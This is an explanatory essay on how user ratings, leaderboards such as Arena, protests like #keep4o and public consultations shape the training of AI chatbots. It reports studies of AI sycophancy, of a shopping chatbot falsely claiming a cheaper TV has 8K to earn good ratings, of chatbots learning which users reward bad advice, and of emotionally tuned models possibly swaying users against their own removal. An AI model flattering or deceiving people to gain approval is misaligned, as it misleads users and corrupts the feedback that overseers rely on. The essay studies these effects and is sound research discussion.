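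Approval may also have had an earlier, indirect effect. Many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that their developers had already trained on preferences. If the approval of flattered users made a commercial model more agreeable in 2023, these small models could have learned the same habit from its answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found that a separate dataset of human preferences scored lower on their internal measure than either kind of training data, which is weak evidence against it.

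Rewards other than user approval can also make a model more agreeable later in training. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final stage of training, which rewarded answers that software can check. That rise was more than five times the effect of its preference training on the same test.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two further sources of inappropriate agreement. A small model trained with an AI judge that scored answers for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judge played down those qualities. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points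 without further training.

### How far approval is to blame

Whether rewarding approval created sycophancy is a separate question from whether rewarding it more would increase sycophancy. Yang and colleagues have the best evidence on the first question. It suggests that small models, at least, can learn most of the behaviour from ordinary text and example answers, so a company that stopped using thumbs ratings should not expect its chatbot to stop flattering people.

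In the simulations, training on approval was enough to produce harmful agreement even when only a few users reliably rewarded it. The experiments with real people suggest that some users would reward it, particularly when they want support in a personal conflict, but not that people reward ever more agreement on every subject. Adding live ratings to the training of an already agreeable model could therefore make it much more agreeable when it gives relationship advice, but have almost no effect on tax questions, or even make it less agreeable there.

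Meta is in a good position to test this. Researchers could give its three versions of the assistant the same problems, including some where the user is clearly in the wrong, and see whether inappropriate agreement rises with the weight on hearts. They would need to report results separately by subject and type of user, since an average could hide a small group whom the model had learned to treat differently.

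## Whether popularity can build on itself in feedback on AI models

Unlike Music Lab's participants, people rating answers in a private chat can't see how others rated them, so in this respect a thumbs-up is better evidence than a like. But websites rank models publicly, users campaign for the ones they love, and companies train new models on reactions to old ones. Any of these could still make popularity build on itself.

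### How Arena ranks models

The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, but those votes don't count.

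Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into scores, giving one score to each chatbot rather than to each answer. These scores allow comparisons between chatbots that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes, A's odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C just as often, A's expected odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is about 69% of votes. On Arena's scale, a chatbot with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of votes.

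A voter who knows which model is top of the ranking can't tell which answer it wrote, so the ranking can't directly influence the vote. Some people try to find out, for example by asking a model its name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says the site discards these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. Video voting was more exposed to copying, because members of an online community could vote on videos that other people had requested. Since March 2026, only the person who requested a video can vote on it.

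In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats, in which people talk to a model of their choice, into blind contests between two random models. It found that models did better if they came from the same company as the one the person had been talking to, perhaps because their answers fitted the conversation better or because people had got used to the style. The companies that people chose most often would have received this help most often, so popularity would have brought more popularity without anyone seeing a tally. When Arena started counting these votes in May, it added a term to its formula to remove the effect.

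### Testing many versions and publishing one

Fair votes can still produce a misleading ranking if companies choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million contests between 243 models. They found that companies could test several unreleased versions on Arena and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before launching Llama 4.

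Every score includes some luck, so picking the highest exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical versions will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

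LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that publishes the higher score benefits from that error.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the problem. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Both figures depend on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead would win 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

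This luck also fades as more votes come in. If a model began with an 11-point advantage from 3,000 votes and then received 9,000 unbiased ones, the advantage would shrink to about 3 points. In Pólya's urn, early luck lasts because drawing a colour makes that colour more likely in later draws, but Arena's later voters don't know which model won earlier votes.

An advantage from appealing to voters' tastes does not fade in this way. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had customised for human preference. Arena changed its rules and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer.

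Presentation also affects rankings. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, in effect giving each its own score. Length had the largest effect. After they adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may sometimes go too far, because the same thing, such as a fuller explanation, can make an answer both longer and better.

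### Can the leaders pull further ahead?

A high rank on Arena might help a company keep that rank. Arena can show leading models more often, and each contest gives the model's company another real request to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models that anyone could download had together received about 30%. If training on this data improves a company's models on Arena, the company will get still more data.

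Singh and colleagues tested the training step on three copies of a small model. They varied how much of the training data came from Arena, then compared each copy with a rival model on 500 difficult requests from the site:

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against the rival | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

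The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. But a model can get better at answering people's requests without learning more facts, so the flat knowledge scores don't rule out a real improvement.

LMArena objects that another AI model judged these answers, not human voters. Singh and colleagues had defended the test by pointing out that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That is reassuring about comparisons between ordinary models, but the test could still overrate a model trained on very similar requests. It is also unclear how much companies actually train on Arena data, though the researchers think it likely that they use it. (Neither side is disinterested. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.)

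Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those from private tests, but Arena has not gone that far. Its April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets any company test several unreleased versions and withdraw one before its score has settled. Arena labels a released model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, and reweights the votes so that appearing more often doesn't in itself raise a score. These measures should remove most of the effect of luck. They don't stop a company from using repeated tests to learn what voters like, and Arena gives companies the conversations from those tests to help them improve.

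*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that rankings like this measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, rather than how well it handles long and consequential tasks. The criticism fits the original contests better than the ranking of AI agents that Arena opened in June 2026, which uses signs such as retries, file downloads and expressions of disapproval. These signs can mislead in other ways. Until September, for example, one of the agent ranking's scores gave models credit for fixing a mistake after the user corrected them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit.

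### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also influence companies by complaining in public, where everyone can see how much support a complaint has. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February despite a second, larger wave of posts.

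Fairly few people wrote the campaign's many posts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and had drawn 58 million views and 1.9 million likes. Those accounts could have supplied all the likes if each had liked 308 of the posts, or one in 200. Plenty of other people probably liked some too, but we can't tell from the total how many. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts and replies from the first nine days. They came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them.

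When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, or sixteen times the number of accounts that Wu found in eight months. The campaign's millions of views and likes could easily make GPT-4o's share of ChatGPT users look larger than it was, yet most people who kept choosing the model apparently never posted under the hashtag.

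The 0.1% is also a poor measure of preference. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select a model. If 5% of users paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. OpenAI also pointed out that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, but people who can't choose a model use whichever one the company gives them, so usage partly reflects the company's choice of default.

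### Should strong feelings count for more?

Some people lose much more than others gain, which gave the protesters a good reply to the argument from numbers. Suppose a new model makes 999 people slightly happier and deprives one person of their main source of comfort. A vote would favour the new model by 999 to 1, but if each gain is worth 1 unit and the loss is worth 2,000, the change does more harm than good.

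Some users did describe losses on that scale. One told OpenAI that GPT-4o had "saved me from anxiety and depression", while another called its removal "a huge blow to business". Lai found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of the posts and of practical dependence in about 13%. In Wu's collection, 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model mentioned trust or an emotional bond, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement.

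But posts don't reliably measure strong feeling. Lai warns that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for an audience, and someone in real distress may post nothing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. If so, the strength of the protest would partly reflect how attached the model had made people, rather than how much good it did them. But people can also become attached to something because it helps them.

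Even taken at face value, the protesters' losses are a stronger reason to keep GPT-4o available than to make every model resemble it. Many protesters wanted a choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai found that about half of the posts with words like "forced" also made demands about rights, compared with 15% of those that said little or nothing about lost choice, though the first group had only 31 posts.

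OpenAI restored the choice of GPT-4o and later gave people more ways to adjust ChatGPT's tone, but it also says that feedback from the subset of paying users who wanted the model back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A minority's preferences therefore affected the models that everyone else used. Other users may have welcomed the changes, but OpenAI couldn't tell from the protest whether they would.

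It is also unclear how much the campaign grew through copying. Wu left out replies and reposts to collect views people had expressed relatively independently. But people usually learn a hashtag from others who use it, and 11% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about the campaign itself, such as its petitions. To measure copying, a researcher would have to randomly vary which protest posts people saw, as the social media experiments did.

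### What researchers learn from Reddit

Public complaints also influence what researchers think users want. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched Reddit's main ChatGPT forum for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025. About 9.5% of the discussions were negative about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 10% were positive. Some users said constant praise made ChatGPT's feedback useless, while others said its support had helped them through trauma or isolation.

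Noshin and colleagues ignored upvotes when they analysed the text, but popularity may have affected which text they collected. They sorted their searches by newest, most relevant, top posts and number of comments. If Reddit returned only some of the matches, the last two would have favoured posts that people had already upvoted or commented on. Comments also outnumbered posts by 39 to 1, so a post that drew many comments added far more text than one that drew none. The researchers didn't test whether either effect changed their results.

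The near tie between positive and negative discussions is especially doubtful. The researchers estimated it with a list of emotional words, so a complaint about praise can be counted as praise. For example, one user was furious that ChatGPT kept opening its answers with words like "Beautiful", which such a list could count as positive. Searching for words about flattery also misses people who didn't notice they were being flattered, like most of the students in the debugging experiment.

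The study is more useful for showing what users do about sycophancy. Some told ChatGPT to challenge them, some learned to skip the compliments, and some tested it with deliberately bad ideas. A company might never think to ask about these habits in a survey. But Noshin and colleagues also recommend that designers keep some sycophancy for people who need emotional support. Before acting on that, a company would need to know how many such people there are and whether the flattery helps them, which it can't learn from forum posts.

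### How retraining could create a loop

Ratings could also influence later ratings without any public discussion. A company trains its model on users' approval, and the new model suits some users better than others. The users it suits stay and rate its answers, while some of the others leave. The company then trains the next model on the ratings of those who stayed.

Meta's trial with hearts measured the first step, the effect of ratings on the model. The size of this effect at other companies depends on how much weight each gives to ratings.

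There is less evidence on who stays. OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update showed that changing the model can affect how often people return, but OpenAI hasn't published which kinds of people returned. Some of the Reddit users said they had switched to another chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI, because of the flattery. The GPT-4o protesters were unhappy for the opposite reason, yet only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Some people complain but stay, and many others probably leave without complaining.

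People can also rate only the answers the model writes. If all four answers that Meta's assistant wrote to a training prompt were effusive, a plain one had no chance of winning, however many users would have preferred it. This follows from the method, but it is unknown how often it happens. Arena is less vulnerable because its voters compare models from competing companies.

The last step, in which the remaining users push the model further in the same direction, is conjecture. An invented example shows how it could work. A chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 480 prefer a warm style and 520 a plain one. A misleading test leads the company to choose the warm style. Each month, 5% of the users who prefer the warm style leave, as do 10% of those who prefer the plain one. New users with the original mix of tastes replace them.

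After two months, just over half of the users prefer the warm style, and their share eventually levels off at about 65%. Nobody has changed their mind or seen anyone else's rating, but the company's data now seem to support its choice. If it had started with the plain style, the data would have ended up supporting that instead.

The example assumes that people leave at very different rates and that their tastes never change. If both groups left equally often, the original majority would remain and a later test could reveal the mistake. The loop could be stronger than in the example if people who receive constant praise come to expect it. Companies can also interrupt the loop, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the April 2025 update.

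Neither Meta's trial nor the simulated-user experiments tested the whole feedback loop. Meta reported a single round of training on hearts. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot over several rounds, but their simulated users couldn't get fed up and stop using it.

A company could test the loop by randomly assigning new users to a warm or a plain model for several months. At the start and the end, it would ask them to choose between the same pairs of answers, without saying which model wrote them. If the people still using the warm model at the end already preferred warm answers at the start, users who didn't must have left. If their choices became warmer over the months, the model probably changed their tastes.

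## Other ways to find out what people want from AI models

An experiment like that could show that a company's ratings had drifted, but the company would still need a better measure. Several alternatives fix different faults. Asking randomly chosen users for ratings, for example, brings in people who would never click unprompted, but it doesn't stop them from favoring flattering answers.

### Hearing from users who don't click

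The most direct way to reduce the bias in self-selected ratings is for the company to choose whom to ask. Its software could pick conversations at random, ask those users whether the answer helped, and remind the ones who don't respond. Some people still won't respond, so some bias will remain. Suppose half of all users are satisfied. If 25% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied ones respond, 62.5% of the responses will be favourable. If reminders and a small payment raise those rates to 80% and 70%, the figure falls to 53%.

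Weighting the clicks a company already has is cheaper, and it works when the company can observe what makes users more or less likely to click. In a hypothetical app, half of the conversations are about coding, where 80% of users are satisfied, and half are about personal problems, where 40% are, so overall satisfaction is 60%. If 1% of coding users and 4% of the others leave a rating, regardless of whether they were satisfied, only 48% of the ratings will be favourable. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations, one half, brings the estimate back to 60%.

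Now suppose that within each topic, dissatisfied users are three times as likely as satisfied ones to click a rating. The ratings would then show 57% approval for coding and 18% for personal problems, or 38% with the topics weighted equally. Also splitting the conversations by country or age would not help, because clicking depends on satisfaction, which the company can't see for people who didn't click.

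In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco took a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored chatbot answers, treated those scores as the truth and simulated users who rated selectively. A plain average of the simulated ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped conversations by topic, but had little information about who clicks, were still off by 22 to 33 points. When the models were given rough figures for how readily people click, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

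Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can read those figures off its own feedback. That seems too optimistic, because clicks alone can't separate how many users are dissatisfied from how readily they click. They also assume that unhappy users click more, which may not be true of Claude's users, since about 80% of their ratings were thumbs-up. A company that is wrong about which users click more could make its estimate less accurate.

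A company could ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, then check what share of the satisfied and dissatisfied users had also clicked a rating without being asked. It could use those two rates to correct the rest of its ratings.

### Asking a cross-section of the public

Even a perfect sample of current users leaves out people who gave up on the product or never tried it. To include them, researchers have to recruit participants outside the product's user base.

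For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries described what they wanted from AI, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the responses on a sliding scale. The British and American participants roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Everyone else came from the English-speaking online workers available in their country, so the dataset doesn't represent the populations of most countries it covers.

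The choice of participants changed which models ranked highest. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than it did overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. With random groups of only 100 people, almost any of the ten best models could come first. OpenAI's models also did much worse than on Chatbot Arena. This may be partly because Kirk and colleagues asked the models for answers of 50 words or fewer and encouraged participants to discuss controversial subjects, while Arena's voters ask more about coding and seem to like long answers.

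A representative sample can still give a poor picture of what people want if the answers they choose from are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between AI-written responses, most of which the researchers had picked to express different values. They then asked 21 models the same questions. The models' English responses matched only 41% of the preferences people had expressed, mostly because the responses rarely reflected traditional values or a concern with security. When a model wrote sets of four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values.

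To get more varied responses, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" together instead of separately, and the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%. They used this method to collect the Community Alignment comparisons, the dataset in which people showed the least preference for agreement. A company could generate responses this way before asking for ratings of any kind.

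### Letting the public write the rules

Researchers can also ask participants how a model should behave in general. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore represents only Americans who had heard of the technology.

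Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements, and turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for a model. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities.

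Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well at maths and general knowledge. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. So public input changed the model, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles people chose. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far models trained this way follow a particular principle.

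Participants mostly agreed with one another, but people can share values without agreeing on how to weigh them when they conflict. Nearly everyone can support honesty and kindness, for example, but the two can conflict when a user asks whether their novel is any good. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the project left such trade-offs to the model.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used specific cases instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each person read between 5 and 20 delicate requests, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism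 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had trained the ranking model partly on human preferences. OpenAI concedes that some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the written rules. The company also didn't show participants its final proposals, so they couldn't say whether it had understood them.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its rules on political content as a result, but declined or deferred proposals on tailored political content and erotica. Its reasons included risks that participants had no reason to consider when judging one conversation at a time, such as political persuasion on a huge scale. Unlike Anthropic's experiment, the project changed a document, and OpenAI did not test how the changes affected a model.

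Its successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), uses the reasons people gave. Participants in the same study had rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary and another wanted relevant Islamic context, preferences that a thumbs-up would not have revealed.

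Hitzig and colleagues turned the criteria into scores and tested them on 982 people, of whom 297 were new to the project. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about three-quarters of pairs. We would expect this gap if people disagree a lot, since no single score can predict each person's choice. The researchers warn against training a model to maximise the score, because it might learn to write long answers that cover every criterion.

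Other groups can now run such exercises without a large AI company. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a tool that lets any community write a constitution for an openly available model. These exercises are still surveys, with the usual problems of who responds and how researchers word the questions. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) adds that surveys about AI often build in Western assumptions.

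### Asking again after people know the outcome

A well-chosen sample of people can still approve of bad advice if they haven't tried it yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delaying the judgment would help. The researchers trained two copies of a small chatbot to give shopping advice. Another AI model played the customers and chose the better of two conversations. For one copy, it chose straight after the advice, while for the other it first learned how the purchase would turn out.

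Asking users to rate a chatbot's advice after they have seen how it turned out removes the reward for false hope. Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the chatbot falsely says that a cheaper model has 8K. The customer is pleased and immediately gives a good rating. If the customer instead rates the advice after switching the television on, the lie lowers the rating, because the chatbot can influence what the customer buys and expects but not whether the television has 8K.

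Liang and colleagues then had 200 real people use the two chatbots in imaginary shopping tasks. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
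| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the chatbot scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.667 after training on delayed feedback. Delayed feedback therefore seems to have reduced sycophancy slightly, but a difference this small on one test is weak evidence, and the training was about shopping rather than flattery.

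Shopping is also an unusually easy case because a buyer can check whether a television has 8K. Someone who left their partner on a chatbot's advice may never know whether the advice was right. The trial used simulated customers for training and told real participants the outcome within minutes, so it doesn't show that a company could get useful ratings from real users weeks later. The users who reply might be those with a notable experience to report, and people who now believe something false because of the chatbot would still be grateful for its help.

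When software can check the result, a company can test whether the code ran or the booking exists instead of asking users. Such checks stop a model from being rewarded for falsely claiming success, but they don't make it candid about everything else. OLMo 3, for example, increasingly agreed with users' opinions.

Another option is to ask people for their considered opinions, though these can differ from what their choices suggest. In PRISM, the qualities people said mattered to them in general were only weakly related to the ones they said had decided their choices in actual conversations. They may have chosen carelessly, or they may not have known what they wanted until they saw it. A company that finds such a gap should investigate it before assuming that the considered opinion is the true one.

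### Combining opinions when groups disagree

However a company collects opinions, it usually has to reduce them to one decision. An average can hide a group that strongly dislikes the result. Suppose a chatbot is comforting people after a death. Sixty of every hundred users are not religious and forty are, and the company is choosing between a purely secular answer and one that leaves room for faith. The table uses invented figures for the share of each group that approves:

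| | Non-religious users | Religious users | Average of all users | Product of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular answer | 95% | 30% | 69% | 0.29 |
| Answer that leaves room for faith | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

The secular answer has the higher average approval, although most religious users dislike it. Multiplying the groups' approval rates instead puts the other answer clearly ahead.

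That product is the rule Huang and colleagues used to choose principles for the public constitution. They call it group-aware consensus:

consensus = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree) × …

Software grouped participants by how they voted and found two groups. A principle needed a score of about 0.72, which it could reach if 85% of each group agreed with it, or if everyone in one group and 72% of the other did. This method applies bridging to AI feedback and, unlike the *Diverse Approval* feed, uses real votes.

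*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly addresses this, since a large group can't simply outvote a small one. But it protects only the groups the software finds. A minority of 5% whose votes mostly resemble everyone else's would be counted as part of a larger group, even if it cared intensely about one principle. Bridging also favours statements too bland to upset anyone, and it can give a small group a veto over something most people badly need.

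Another approach is to keep track of disagreement instead of averaging it away. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who developed distributional preference learning. Instead of a single score for each answer, the reward model predicts a range of scores, which one version describes with an average μ and a spread σ. It assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

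where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose A has an average of 6 and a spread of 3, while B has an average of 5 and a spread of 1. The formula predicts that people will choose A about 62% of the time. A company that looked only at averages would pick A. A more cautious one could subtract the spread from each average, which gives 3 for A and 4 for B, and pick B.

A wide spread could also prompt the chatbot to ask a question, such as whether the grieving user is religious. But the spread alone doesn't show who disagrees, and careless ratings can widen it too. It also can't reflect the opinions of a group that never rated anything.

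PRISM shows what averages can conceal. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of participants choosing one model for everyone. Panels of 100 white people tended to pick models that pleased the population slightly more on average than those picked by representative panels, but non-white people were worse off. No choice satisfied everyone, and even the most popular model among Americans was their first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

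Personalisation avoids the problem by giving different people different answers, which is sensible for tone or religious belief. It is riskier when the model learns from approval. In simulations, Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot that adapts to each user can learn which users reward bad advice.

### When a popular answer should lose

Some answers would be wrong even if every user approved of them. In one *CoVal* request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. The manager might approve of a plan for doing this, but the women who lose the jobs don't get to rate it. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people's preferences can conflict with the interests of others, and that people can want things that are bad for themselves.

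Companies deal with such cases by writing down how a model should behave. In constitutional training, an AI model compares two responses against a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices help train the chatbot. Staff can also test a finished model against the written rules. The rules do little unless somebody checks that the model follows them and can stop a launch if it doesn't, as OpenAI found with its flattering update.

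Expert reviewers can notice problems with behaviour that users enjoy, as some of OpenAI's testers did. They can also be wrong, or mistake their own taste for good behaviour. It makes sense to let them block a popular model when they can point to a specific harm, such as encouraging someone's delusions, but to give less weight to their general sense of its personality.

A handful of employees write the rules and choose the experts, so the obvious objection is that companies are deciding what is good for everyone. Clicks at least give users some influence. Public consultation doesn't fully answer the objection, because the company still picks the questions and decides which results to accept. Tahaei and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues, who found that AI companies' public engagement often put business interests ahead of society's needs.

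Defenders of written rules can reply that companies make these choices under any method. Meta's researchers, not its users, decided how much weight to give hearts. Written rules at least make the choices visible. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the hidden judgements of paid annotators. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also calls its rules a public reference point that people can criticise.

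This is a good argument for written rules over secret reward weights, but people may be able to read a rule without having any power to change it. Companies could give the public more influence by letting an outside body run the consultation, publishing the proposals they reject with their reasons, and letting independent researchers test whether models follow the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken some of these steps. Both released the data from their consultations, so outsiders can at least check whether the companies summarised them fairly.

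### What the alternatives cost

Paying participants is cheap by the standards of AI companies. PRISM paid its 1,500 participants £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 in total before recruitment fees and researchers' salaries. A larger study in many languages would cost far more, but still very little compared with training a leading model.

Time and skilled labour are harder to reduce. For the public constitution, three people separately merged similar statements and then reconciled their versions. OpenAI found that a researcher reading participants' comments noticed things its automated method missed, such as how people wanted a model to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent. But it doesn't expect reading comments this way to work with many more participants. Delayed feedback is even slower, and a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks can't wait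 six months to learn whether the last version gave good career advice.

Thumbs ratings are free and arrive within minutes, which makes them very useful for finding faults. Ten thumbs-down clicks on the same invented court case are enough reason to investigate, even though they don't show how many other people saw it. A sudden rise in thumbs-down the day after an update is also worth checking. Engineers can confirm the fault themselves, then examine a random sample of conversations to estimate how common it is.
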